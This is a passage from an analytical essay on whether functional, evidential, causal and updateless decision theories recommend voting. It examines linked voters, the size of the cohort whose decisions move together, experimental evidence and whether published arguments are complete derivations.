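Very few voters know about FDT. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that someone who votes because of it belongs to such a tiny cohort that they should stay home until the theory spreads. In the exchange with Beckstead, Abram Demski similarly says that a person whose answer would change because of decision theory is probably in a very small group of voters and should mostly act as if they had one vote. Demski suspects that this reasoning may underestimate the effect, but doesn't explain why.

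The number of linked votes needed to justify voting depends on the stakes. In the invented election, a handful is enough for members who value winning at 1,000 times the cost of voting. A US presidential election requires far more. In a state where each vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, a voter who values the time spent voting at $10 and winning at $1,000 needs about 100,000 linked votes. It is hard to believe that so many people in such states use FDT to decide whether to vote.

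Yudkowsky replies that FDT mostly agrees with what people thought before they encountered any decision theory. Someone who was going to vote for ordinary reasons, and then learned the causal argument against voting, can use FDT just to set that argument aside. They can then decide roughly together with everyone who never heard the argument.

This works if the person's decision is the ordinary one. But if the person finds a flaw in FDT and stays at home, millions of people who have never heard the causal argument will still vote. The votes that would change belong to the small group of people who took that argument seriously and then looked for an answer to it. The same difficulty arose with Soares's two calculators, which share one step of a longer calculation. The cohort is large if the voter is choosing the output of the ordinary step, and small if the voter is choosing whether to trust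 it. People who vote without consulting any theory may well belong to the large cohort, but they don't need an answer to the causal argument.

### The evidential case

EDT avoids the problem of the tiny cohort because it counts any correlation between voters' choices, whether or not they share an algorithm. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues on this basis that EDT can require people to vote where CDT does not. The paper is about "lumpy" goods, which arrive only when contributions pass a threshold. Elections are one example, and factory farming is another, since a farm doesn't cut production each time one customer buys less meat. The argument assumes that a contribution is not worth the effort, even counting everyone's interests, unless it is critical to getting the good.

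EDT and CDT can value a contribution to such goods very differently, because a contribution that has almost no chance of being decisive can still be good evidence that enough other people will contribute to pass the threshold.

The example is an election between Daisy and Donald, in which Daisy is much the better candidate. The voter lives in New Jersey, where forecasters expect Daisy to get between 56% and 64% of the vote and give her well over a 99% chance of winning the state. A causal voter should stay at home. But people who resemble this voter also live in swing states, and they may decide to vote for the same reasons. If so, Daisy is more likely to win the election given that the New Jersey voter votes.

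Barnett's causal defence of voting does not cover this case, so linked votes can matter here even to public-spirited voters. Linked votes made little difference to them in the invented election because every member's vote had about the same chance of being decisive. Suppose instead that one linked voter in ten lives where a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and the rest live in safe states, where the chance is close to zero. The average chance across the group is then about 1 in 100 million. If voting costs each member $10, the group's voting is worthwhile if the better result benefits the country by more than $1 billion, or about $3 per American.

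The paper's evidence for the correlation is that members of the same demographic group tend to vote alike. In the United States, for instance, Republican voters are more likely to be white, male, rural and without a college degree. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because voters already know which groups they belong to. If a woman knows that 65% of people like her support Daisy, she may learn nothing more about them from her own vote. For EDT, the correlation must remain after she accounts for everything she knows.

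### Links to opponents

Whatever brings a voter to the polls may also bring out people who will vote the other way. For example, supporters of both candidates may reason in the same way about whether to vote in bad weather. This objection applies to both EDT and FDT, and we can use the invented election to calculate how much it matters. Suppose the cohort still contains 1,000 allies, but their decisions are now linked to those of some opponents too. As before, b is one voter's private benefit from winning, B is the benefit to everyone, and c is the cost of voting. The public-spirited voter counts the costs of all the linked voters, including the opponents.

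| Linked opponents | Worthwhile for a self-interested voter | Worthwhile for a public-spirited voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b above 2.6c | B above 2,620c |
| 500 | b above 5.4c | B above 8,100c |
| 900 | b above 29c | B above 55,000c |
| 1,000 | Never | Never |

A single unlinked vote is worthwhile if the benefit is above about 3,000c. A self-interested voter therefore still has a much stronger reason to vote with 900 linked opponents than with no links. For a public-spirited voter, links to opponents make the case for voting weaker than it would be for a single unlinked vote, because they multiply the costs by the total number of linked voters but the benefit only by the difference between the two sides. With 1,100 linked opponents, voting would lower the chance of winning, so both kinds of voter should stay at home even if voting were free.

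*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that exact cancellation is unlikely, since whatever draws Daisy's supporters to the polls is unlikely to draw the same number of Donald's. But even if the effects are unequal, the expected difference is zero, or close to it, when the voter has no idea which side would gain more. The voter needs some reason to think that allies' decisions are more closely linked to the voter's own than opponents' decisions are. Whether there is such a reason depends on what the voter's decision was based on. Enthusiasm for Daisy's policies is common among her supporters and rare among Donald's, but dislike of queuing in the rain is probably about as common in both groups. The paper also notes that political polarization could strengthen the links with both allies and opponents.

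EDT has a stranger implication for a voter whose choices tend to be the opposite of other people's. Suppose an undecided voter chooses more or less at random and has always backed the loser. Given that record, this person's vote for the worse candidate is evidence that the better one will win, so EDT recommends voting for the worse one. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* accepts this result but points out that it can't apply to most people. If one person in a group of ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of the nine still makes the same choice as eight others.

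### When other evidence makes a vote uninformative

Before an election, people can look at polls, past results and published forecasts. Beyond these, one more vote adds very little information about any one person, but that information adds up over many people.

Suppose every supporter of a candidate turns out with the same probability, and a voter initially considers all values of that probability equally likely. The voter then learns what n other supporters will do. By the standard rule for updating on such a sample, the voter's estimate of turnout among the remaining supporters is higher by 1/(n + 3) if the voter votes than if the voter stays at home. With a million remaining supporters, one vote is evidence of this many more:

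| What the voter has learned | Extra votes expected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 333,000 |
| What one friend will do | 250,000 |
| What 1,000 supporters will do | 1,000 |
| What 100,000 supporters will do | 10 |

An accurate poll of 1,000 people removes nearly all of the evidence that a voter's choice gives about other people's choices, but one vote is still evidence of about 1,000 more. Past elections also leave some uncertainty, because turnout changes. If the voter expects 50% turnout this year, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, one vote is evidence of about 1,600 more among a million supporters. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* describes a similar Bayesian argument that people should treat their own choice as a sample of one, because ignoring a sample of one would commit them to ignoring samples of any size.

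These figures rest on the generous assumption that the voter is a random member of the group. Voters know a good deal about their own reasons. Someone who notices a strong wish to vote already has whatever evidence that wish gives about similar people, and voting adds little to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Demski applies it to Newcomb's problem: if the predictor knows no more about the agent's choice than the agent does, an EDT agent eventually learns to take both boxes. A voter who turns out because of an argument about EDT is even less like a random supporter, so the problem of the tiny cohort returns.

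### Whether declining to update restores the link

Yudkowsky expects EDT to rate a vote as much less important than FDT does, and compares knowing past turnout to seeing the box's contents in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that sees money in the box takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. On his account, the same applies to a voter who has seen how many similar people voted in previous elections, or has watched a friend announce their vote that morning. These observations screen off the evidence that voting would otherwise give about how similar people vote. An updateless voter evaluates the policy from a standpoint before these observations, so they cannot weaken the link between that voter's choice and the choices of similar people.

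Demski recommends a rough version of this, in which a voter asks how strongly their decision correlates with other people's, and then how strongly it would correlate if they forgot some of what they know. Demski says the correlation usually increases a lot. In the table above, forgetting the poll of 1,000 people raises the number of extra votes from 1,000 to 333,000.

That jump is hard to accept as a measure of how many people decide together, because nothing about the supporters has changed. The number depends on how much the voter chooses to ignore, and Demski describes the choice of a starting point as a basic problem for UDT. In Dai's urn example, the updateless agent ended up using the balls it had seen just as a Bayesian would, because the colours didn't depend on its output. The voter should treat past turnout the same way, unless earlier voters decided by the same reasoning the voter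 is using. The transparent box is different because the predictor filled it according to what the agent would do on seeing it full. Declining to update can preserve that kind of link between an agent's decision and what it sees only where the link already exists.

FDT doesn't need updatelessness to handle people who have yet to vote in this election. If another voter's decision comes from the same computation as its own, an FDT agent supposes that both decisions change together, whatever happened in the last election. For the same reason, it would cooperate with its twin even after seeing a long record of the twin's moves. Updatelessness matters only for votes the agent has already observed, like the friend's. FDT therefore relies on logical dependence between voters to avoid screening off, and Yudkowsky gives no way to measure that dependence.

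Forgetting also puts opponents back among the voters who decide together. A voter who learned from the news which candidate is better would not know, without that news, which side they were going to support. The policy of voting for whichever candidate seems better then leads people on both sides to vote, and it helps only if their information points to the better candidate more often than not. A preference that is part of the utility function would survive the forgetting, because Dai's agents have their utility functions before any input arrives. But many political opinions rest on observations, and a voter who forgets the turnout figures while remembering those observations needs a reason for treating them differently.

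### How people reason about like-minded voters

Some people seem to treat their own vote as a sign of other people's. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides elections. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, participants imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and another 4 million independents. One theory was that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other was that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win.

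More participants said they would vote when they thought supporters' turnout would decide the result. One vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only under this one could it be a sign that Party A would win. Under the other theory, as in the opponents' objection, both parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, so a vote that is a sign of high turnout in Party A is equally a sign of high turnout in the other party, and the two cancel. The participants' answers moved in the direction EDT would recommend.

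The result has other possible explanations. Participants who heard that supporters would decide were also more likely to think their own decision would affect other supporters, which neither EDT nor FDT implies. They may also have felt voting was more important, as people might after hearing a campaign's appeal to its base. Wikisum objects that people may not do what they say in a hypothetical survey.

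An experiment on 38 undergraduates in the same paper casts doubt on whether people reason as FDT recommends. The participants held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. Their tolerance changed in whichever direction they believed was a sign of long life. This is another form of the smoking lesion problem, because changing how long one endures cold water does not change one's life expectancy. A simple version of EDT recommends acting to produce the good sign and FDT does not, so these participants behaved more like EDT agents.

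*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) reports a related pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many people defect when they know the other player's move, whether that player defected or cooperated, but cooperate when they don't know it. This fits evidential reasoning with ordinary updating, since one's own choice gives no further evidence about a move one already knows. The paper discusses such behaviour as "quasi-magical thinking".

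Researchers have also found that people who do something tend to think it more common than people who do the alternative. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites a 1985 meta-analysis of this effect by Brian Mullen and colleagues, and mentions later work in which people judged a group more accurately after considering what they themselves would do. People's own choices are therefore some evidence of what others will do, but voters give that evidence too much weight. In two field studies described in *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us*, voters expected their party's share to rise if nonvoters also voted, and overestimated its support even after the researchers had shown them poll-based forecasts. The most committed voters overestimated it most. White (2012), in *Voters overrate favorite candidates*, reports a study co-authored by the economist Charles Manski. In every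 election it covered, people gave their preferred candidate a higher chance of winning than the other candidate's supporters did, so they can't all have been reading the evidence correctly.

### Links between actual voters

Election results are better evidence of how voters' decisions are linked than voters' belief that others will do the same, which could be common and still be false. In *Election Turnout Statistics in Many Countries*, Borghesi, Raynal and Bouchaud (2012) studied 77 elections in 11 countries and found that nearby places had similar turnout rates, with the correlation falling slowly with distance. Their model reproduces this pattern by giving each voter an individual inclination, an influence specific to the town, and another influence that spreads gradually between towns. Turnout decisions are therefore not independent. But the last two influences are common causes, and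 voters who know about conditions in their own area have already taken some of them into account.

People also influence one another directly. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites an experiment by David Nickerson in households with two registered voters. When a canvasser urged one of them in person to vote, 60% of the effect passed to the other. In an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, people who saw which of their friends had voted were slightly more likely to vote than people who saw only general information. If voting, and telling others about it, brings out a housemate, a voter who follows CDT can count part of a second vote, even if the two decisions aren't logically dependent.

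Secretly changing one voter's mind can't reveal logical dependence either, since nobody thinks a physical change to one person's decision would affect people who never learn of it. Researchers could instead give the same argument about voting to many people who have no contact with one another and count how many change their plans. Quattrone and Tversky's survey was a small experiment of this sort. A larger one could estimate the size of the group whose turnout depends on a particular step of reasoning, which is roughly the cohort Yudkowsky has in mind. A causal theorist could accept the estimate and call the argument a common cause of those decisions, just as the twins' shared code is a common cause of theirs.

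## Whether the informal arguments are derivations

A causal decision theorist and an FDT theorist could agree on every result of an experiment on voters and still disagree about whether one of those voters should vote, so it matters how much of each side's conclusion follows from its stated premises. A derivation is an argument whose conclusion follows by stated rules from a stated algorithm and world model, with no step assumed just to reach the desired answer. Arguments about UDT and FDT often contain code and payoffs, which makes them look like derivations even when an essential step is missing.

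### Six tests

An argument that a decision theory recommends cooperating or voting should pass these tests:

- It states the agent's algorithm. Otherwise its author can fill the gap to suit the answer, as Nesov complained when McAllister supplied a mathematical intuition for the two-input game.
- It states the world model, and that world could contain agents who use the algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion has a problem here. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion, and the agent's beliefs would be false. They advise philosophers to abandon the example.
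- It gives a rule for working out from the description whose choices depend on whose. The two world-programs for the twin dilemma differ in a single line, and whoever writes that line decides whether the twins cooperate.
- It compares all the policies that matter. In a cohort of 10,000 voters, comparing only "everyone votes" with "nobody votes" misses a lottery that is better than both.
- It settles ties and chooses among multiple solutions. The copies in the two-input game can end up with nothing if they have no good way to do this.
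- It defines success, if it concludes that one theory is better than another. An argument about what an agent will do can skip this test, but an argument about which theory the agent ought to follow can't.

### How the published arguments do

The table applies these tests to the main arguments. "Partly" means that the authors describe the item without making it exact.

| Argument | Algorithm | World model | Rule for dependence | Policies compared | Ties and multiple solutions | Success |
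|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT with a twin | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None arise | Partly |
| FDT with a twin | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | None arise | Partly |
| Proof-searching UDT agent with a twin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None arise | Not needed |
| Two FairBots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation with imperfect signals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| FDT with ten voters | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | None arise | Partly |
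| FDT in a real election | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The informal arguments about twins fail as derivations mainly because, in each version, the writers themselves decide that the two moves vary together. Soares and Fallenstein draw a graph in which one algorithm determines both players' moves, and say that UDT might reason from a model like it. They add that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalize the suppositions involved. Yudkowsky and Soares give payoffs and describe the FDT agent's reasoning in words, without a graph for this case, though Topper later drew one.

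If the twins are machines, the agent can work out from their code how their choices are linked. Slepnev's proof-searching agent does this, so it does derive cooperation, however one interprets the value of 4 it finds for defecting. People have no source code to search, so anyone making the argument about them would need some way to learn the link from observation.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate lacks only a comparison of payoffs. One can add that comparison by treating the choice of program as the decision, as in program equilibrium, but then the person choosing the program needs only an ordinary causal reason for the choice.

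Topper programmed the FDT agents in his simulation to do the same thing whenever they receive the same signal. The simulation therefore assumes that their choices are linked. It can show what happens to such agents, but not that any actual agents' choices are linked.

The simulated agents also choose their response to each signal separately. With the usual payoffs, this gives only one solution, because cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3 whatever the opponent does. That solution is not always the best policy. Some runs used random payoffs, which can allow more than one solution. Suppose everyone follows FDT, the signals are 90% accurate, and a lone defector gets 7.1 instead of 10. Cooperating on every signal is then a solution, with an average payoff of 7. Cooperating only on the signal "FDT" is also a solution, with an average of about 6.44, because an agent that changed its response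 to just one of the other signals would do worse on that signal. The arbitrary tie-breaking rule that Topper assumes doesn't help here, because neither solution involves a tie. Comparing whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, would select cooperating on every signal.

The example of ten voters, each of whom pays $1,000 to vote and receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote, is nearly a complete derivation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare only universal voting with universal abstention, but randomizing would not help. If each person votes with probability m, each person's expected payoff is 1,000,000m¹⁰ − 1,000m, which is highest when m is 1. The missing step is the inference from "everyone in the group follows FDT" to "their decisions depend on one another", and Kollin's two approximations of FDT show that this inference can fail.

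Topper and Yudkowsky give neither a model of a real election nor the number of linked voters in one. The invented election with a cohort of 1,000 includes a model and a comparison of the policies, but it assumes the cohort's size. A complete argument would need an estimate of how many votes depend on the same step of reasoning and which side those votes are on, as well as a rule for cohorts that respond to each other. Feddersen and Sandroni's turnout model has such a rule because it solves for an equilibrium between two groups. Their model doesn't derive the link between members of a group either, but it gives the link an explicit source, a sense of duty with a stated payoff.

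### Causal reasoning about decision rules

One way to make FDT more exact is to keep the machinery of CDT and change as little as possible. MacDermott and colleagues do this with graphs in which every ordinary variable has an extra cause, called its mechanism. The mechanism fixes how likely each value of the variable is, given its other causes. The mechanism of an agent's act is its decision rule. If A is the act, R the rule, O the agent's observation and U its utility, the theories maximize these quantities:

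- EDT: E(U | A = a, O = o)
- CDT: E(U | do(A = a), O = o)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

The CDT and FDT formulas use the same *do* operation as before, but FDT applies it to a graph that includes logical dependence.

In the twin dilemma, the result depends on what it means for a player to set its own rule. If it means changing what the shared source code compiles to only on the player's own machine, the player defects. If it means changing what the code compiles to on every machine that runs it, the graph needs an arrow from the player's rule to the twin's, and the player cooperates.

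Once the graph is chosen, everything that follows is mechanical. This is useful progress because it reduces the disagreement about twins to whether to draw one arrow, though it doesn't settle that question.

The arrow's direction also depends on who draws the graph. It runs from the player to the twin in the player's graph, and the other way in the twin's. Two people studying the physical causes of an event would expect to draw the same arrows. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could draw influence in both directions, but they model the world from one agent's point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid the asymmetry by drawing arrows from a shared function to both acts, but they then have to decide which acts the function controls.

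An agent can reason evidentially, causally or logically, and can update on its observations or not. These choices give six theories:

| Theory | Twin dilemma | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Cooperate | Take both | How acts correlate with outcomes |
| CDT | Defect | Take both | The physical effects of acts |
| FDT with updating | Cooperate | Take both | The logical effects of acts |
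| Updateless EDT | Cooperate | Take one | How rules correlate with outcomes |
| Updateless CDT | Defect | Take one | The physical effects of rules |
| FDT | Cooperate | Take one | The logical effects of rules |

Updating makes no difference in the twin dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this is true of a twin version of any game in which each player makes one choice before observing anything.

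Their graphs can also show that a description is incoherent. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem fills the second box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and the description doesn't specify what the agent will have seen. An agent could decide to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Every prediction about this agent would be wrong, so the predictor could not be reliable. In a graph, the prediction and the act would depend on each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule, which includes what to do on seeing a full box.

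### The dispute over graphs drawn by hand

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to define FDT without a hand-drawn graph. They first write it with an operator, *true*, which would take a mathematical statement and calculate how probable everything else would be if that statement held. Since they could not define this operator, they made a graph of the dependences one of FDT's inputs. They argue that CDT also takes a graph as an input, and nobody dismisses it for that reason.

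Soares and Fallenstein also argue that even CDT's graph is hard to specify. The graph treats the agent's act as a single node, but an act arises from many transistors or neurons. Suppose a machine might overheat, and some of its choices take more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the risk of overheating, and it isn't obvious how to draw one that includes it.

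The usual reply is that methods exist for learning causal graphs from data, but none yet for learning logical ones. MacDermott and colleagues describe what each theory would need. For CDT, a researcher could find similar agents who face the same problem, assign them acts at random, and record how well they do. The assignment must come from outside so that a predictor could not have foreseen it. For updateless CDT, the researcher would assign decision rules instead of acts. For EDT, the researcher only has to observe what agents do and what happens to them. For FDT, nobody can yet say how an agent could find out what it needs to know, even in principle. Topper suggests that a neural network able to find causal connections might also find logical ones, but this is speculation, since nobody has built such a method.

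As the defence shows, an argument may start from a graph, and its conclusion follows if the graph is right. But a causal theorist and an FDT theorist usually agree about the physical arrows and disagree about whether a choice should be treated as changing anything along the logical ones. So an FDT argument that takes the logical graph as given assumes the disputed point, while a CDT argument that takes the physical graph as given assumes something both sides accept.

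Better methods of learning might not resolve the twin dilemma. Suppose two machines load their code from one shared file. If a researcher overrides one machine's move, the other's stays the same, but if the researcher edits the file before the machines load it, both moves change. These are ordinary causal experiments, and both sides would predict the same results. They would still disagree about whether deciding resembles overriding one move or editing the file, and no further experiment on the machines would settle that. Learning methods would help more with voters, because nobody knows how many of their decisions would change together.

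Another option is to give up logical graphs. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. It also avoids a trap that catches ordinary EDT, a blackmail problem due to Soares and Fallenstein. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true:

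- there are no termites, and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and she will not pay

After receiving the letter, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. An updateless EDT agent compares rules before any letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites. A rule of refusing has an expected loss of 1,000,000p dollars. A rule of paying has the same expected loss plus 1,000(1 − p) dollars, because the agent pays 1,000 dollars whenever there are no termites. The updateless agent therefore refuses, as an FDT agent does.

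For voters, this substitution leaves the starting point unspecified, because updateless EDT has no rule for choosing which evidence to set aside. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the link between the learning agents is again partly an input because they share a correlation device, so these agents offer only a partial way to find the correlations.

### What it means for a theory to do better

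Proponents of FDT often argue from results. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the average utility its followers get when they face a problem repeatedly. They limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This excludes problems that reward people for following CDT.

They acknowledge that this definition is informal. Suppose a game contains a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. That FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. It seems fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for matching its own copy, but they know of no general way to translate a problem from one theory to another. They also say they do not know whether FDT is the best decision theory, or how to define "best" formally.

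Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and expects selfish CDT agents to do best by that measure.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors call theories right without defining success. His examples include Joyce's remark that CDT "has it right" in Newcomb's problem and Levinstein and Soares's verdict that EDT gets such cases right. He also objects that authors seldom separate what an agent believes from what is true.

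His own framework represents a population by a set of equations. Each agent is one combination of background factors, and the equations turn those factors into an act and a utility. One variable records which decision theory the agent follows, and another records the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. According to that model:

- an EDT agent picks the act with the highest average utility among the people who in fact do it
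- a CDT agent picks the act that would give the highest average utility if someone imposed it on everybody
- an agent who follows "personal decision theory", which Sjölander proposes, picks the act that would give that particular agent the highest utility

Sjölander measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow d, perhaps through education. He assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other. EDT and CDT both rely on population averages, so each recommends one act to everybody, and CDT recommends the best such act. Personal decision theory can recommend different acts to different people.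 If smoking benefits 60% of people and harms the rest, CDT recommends smoking to everyone, while personal decision theory recommends it only to the 60%.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. The average utility of imposing theory d is

E(U(d)) = x × P(agents take both boxes) + z × P(the predictor expects them to take one).

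Under CDT, everyone takes both boxes. Under EDT, everyone takes one, provided the predictions correlate strongly enough with people's choices in the existing population. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. The average payoff under CDT minus that under EDT is then x − zΔ, so CDT does better when Δ is less than x/z. With the usual values of $1,000 for x and $1,000,000 for z, this threshold is 0.001.

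If the predictor examines how people decide and is right 99% of the time under either theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000. If she uses only age and education, teaching people a new theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. She could still have an excellent record in the existing population if age and education correlate with people's choices there, and EDT agents would take one box because of that record. Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem give the predictor's accuracy but not Δ, so we can't tell from them which theory does better by this measure.

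Sjölander doesn't include FDT in the comparison, but the result extends to any theory that recommends the same act to everyone, if the predictor treats theories with the same recommendation alike. An FDT agent with an accurate graph would take one box from the predictor who examines how people decide and both boxes from the one who relies on age and education, so it would match the better theory each time. Researchers could estimate Δ by teaching a theory to randomly chosen people and seeing whether the predictions about them change. An ordinary causal experiment could therefore supply something close to the arrow that FDT needs in Newcomb's problem.

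The framework does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma or voting, because its agents act independently, and Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future research. Extending the measure to them would not be straightforward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, imposing a theory on the whole population changes both players. Each player then gets 7 under any theory that makes everyone cooperate, including a simple rule of always cooperating with strangers. The measure would reward cooperation whether or not the players' decisions depended on each other, so it could not show that logical dependence makes cooperation rational.

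In an election, the result would depend on which people the policy-maker could reach. With the two opposing cohorts of 1,000, getting only the trailing cohort to vote benefits its members, but getting both to vote leaves everyone worse off. Anyone using the measure would first have to decide whose theory changes along with the voter's, a question they were supposed to settle using the size of the cohort.
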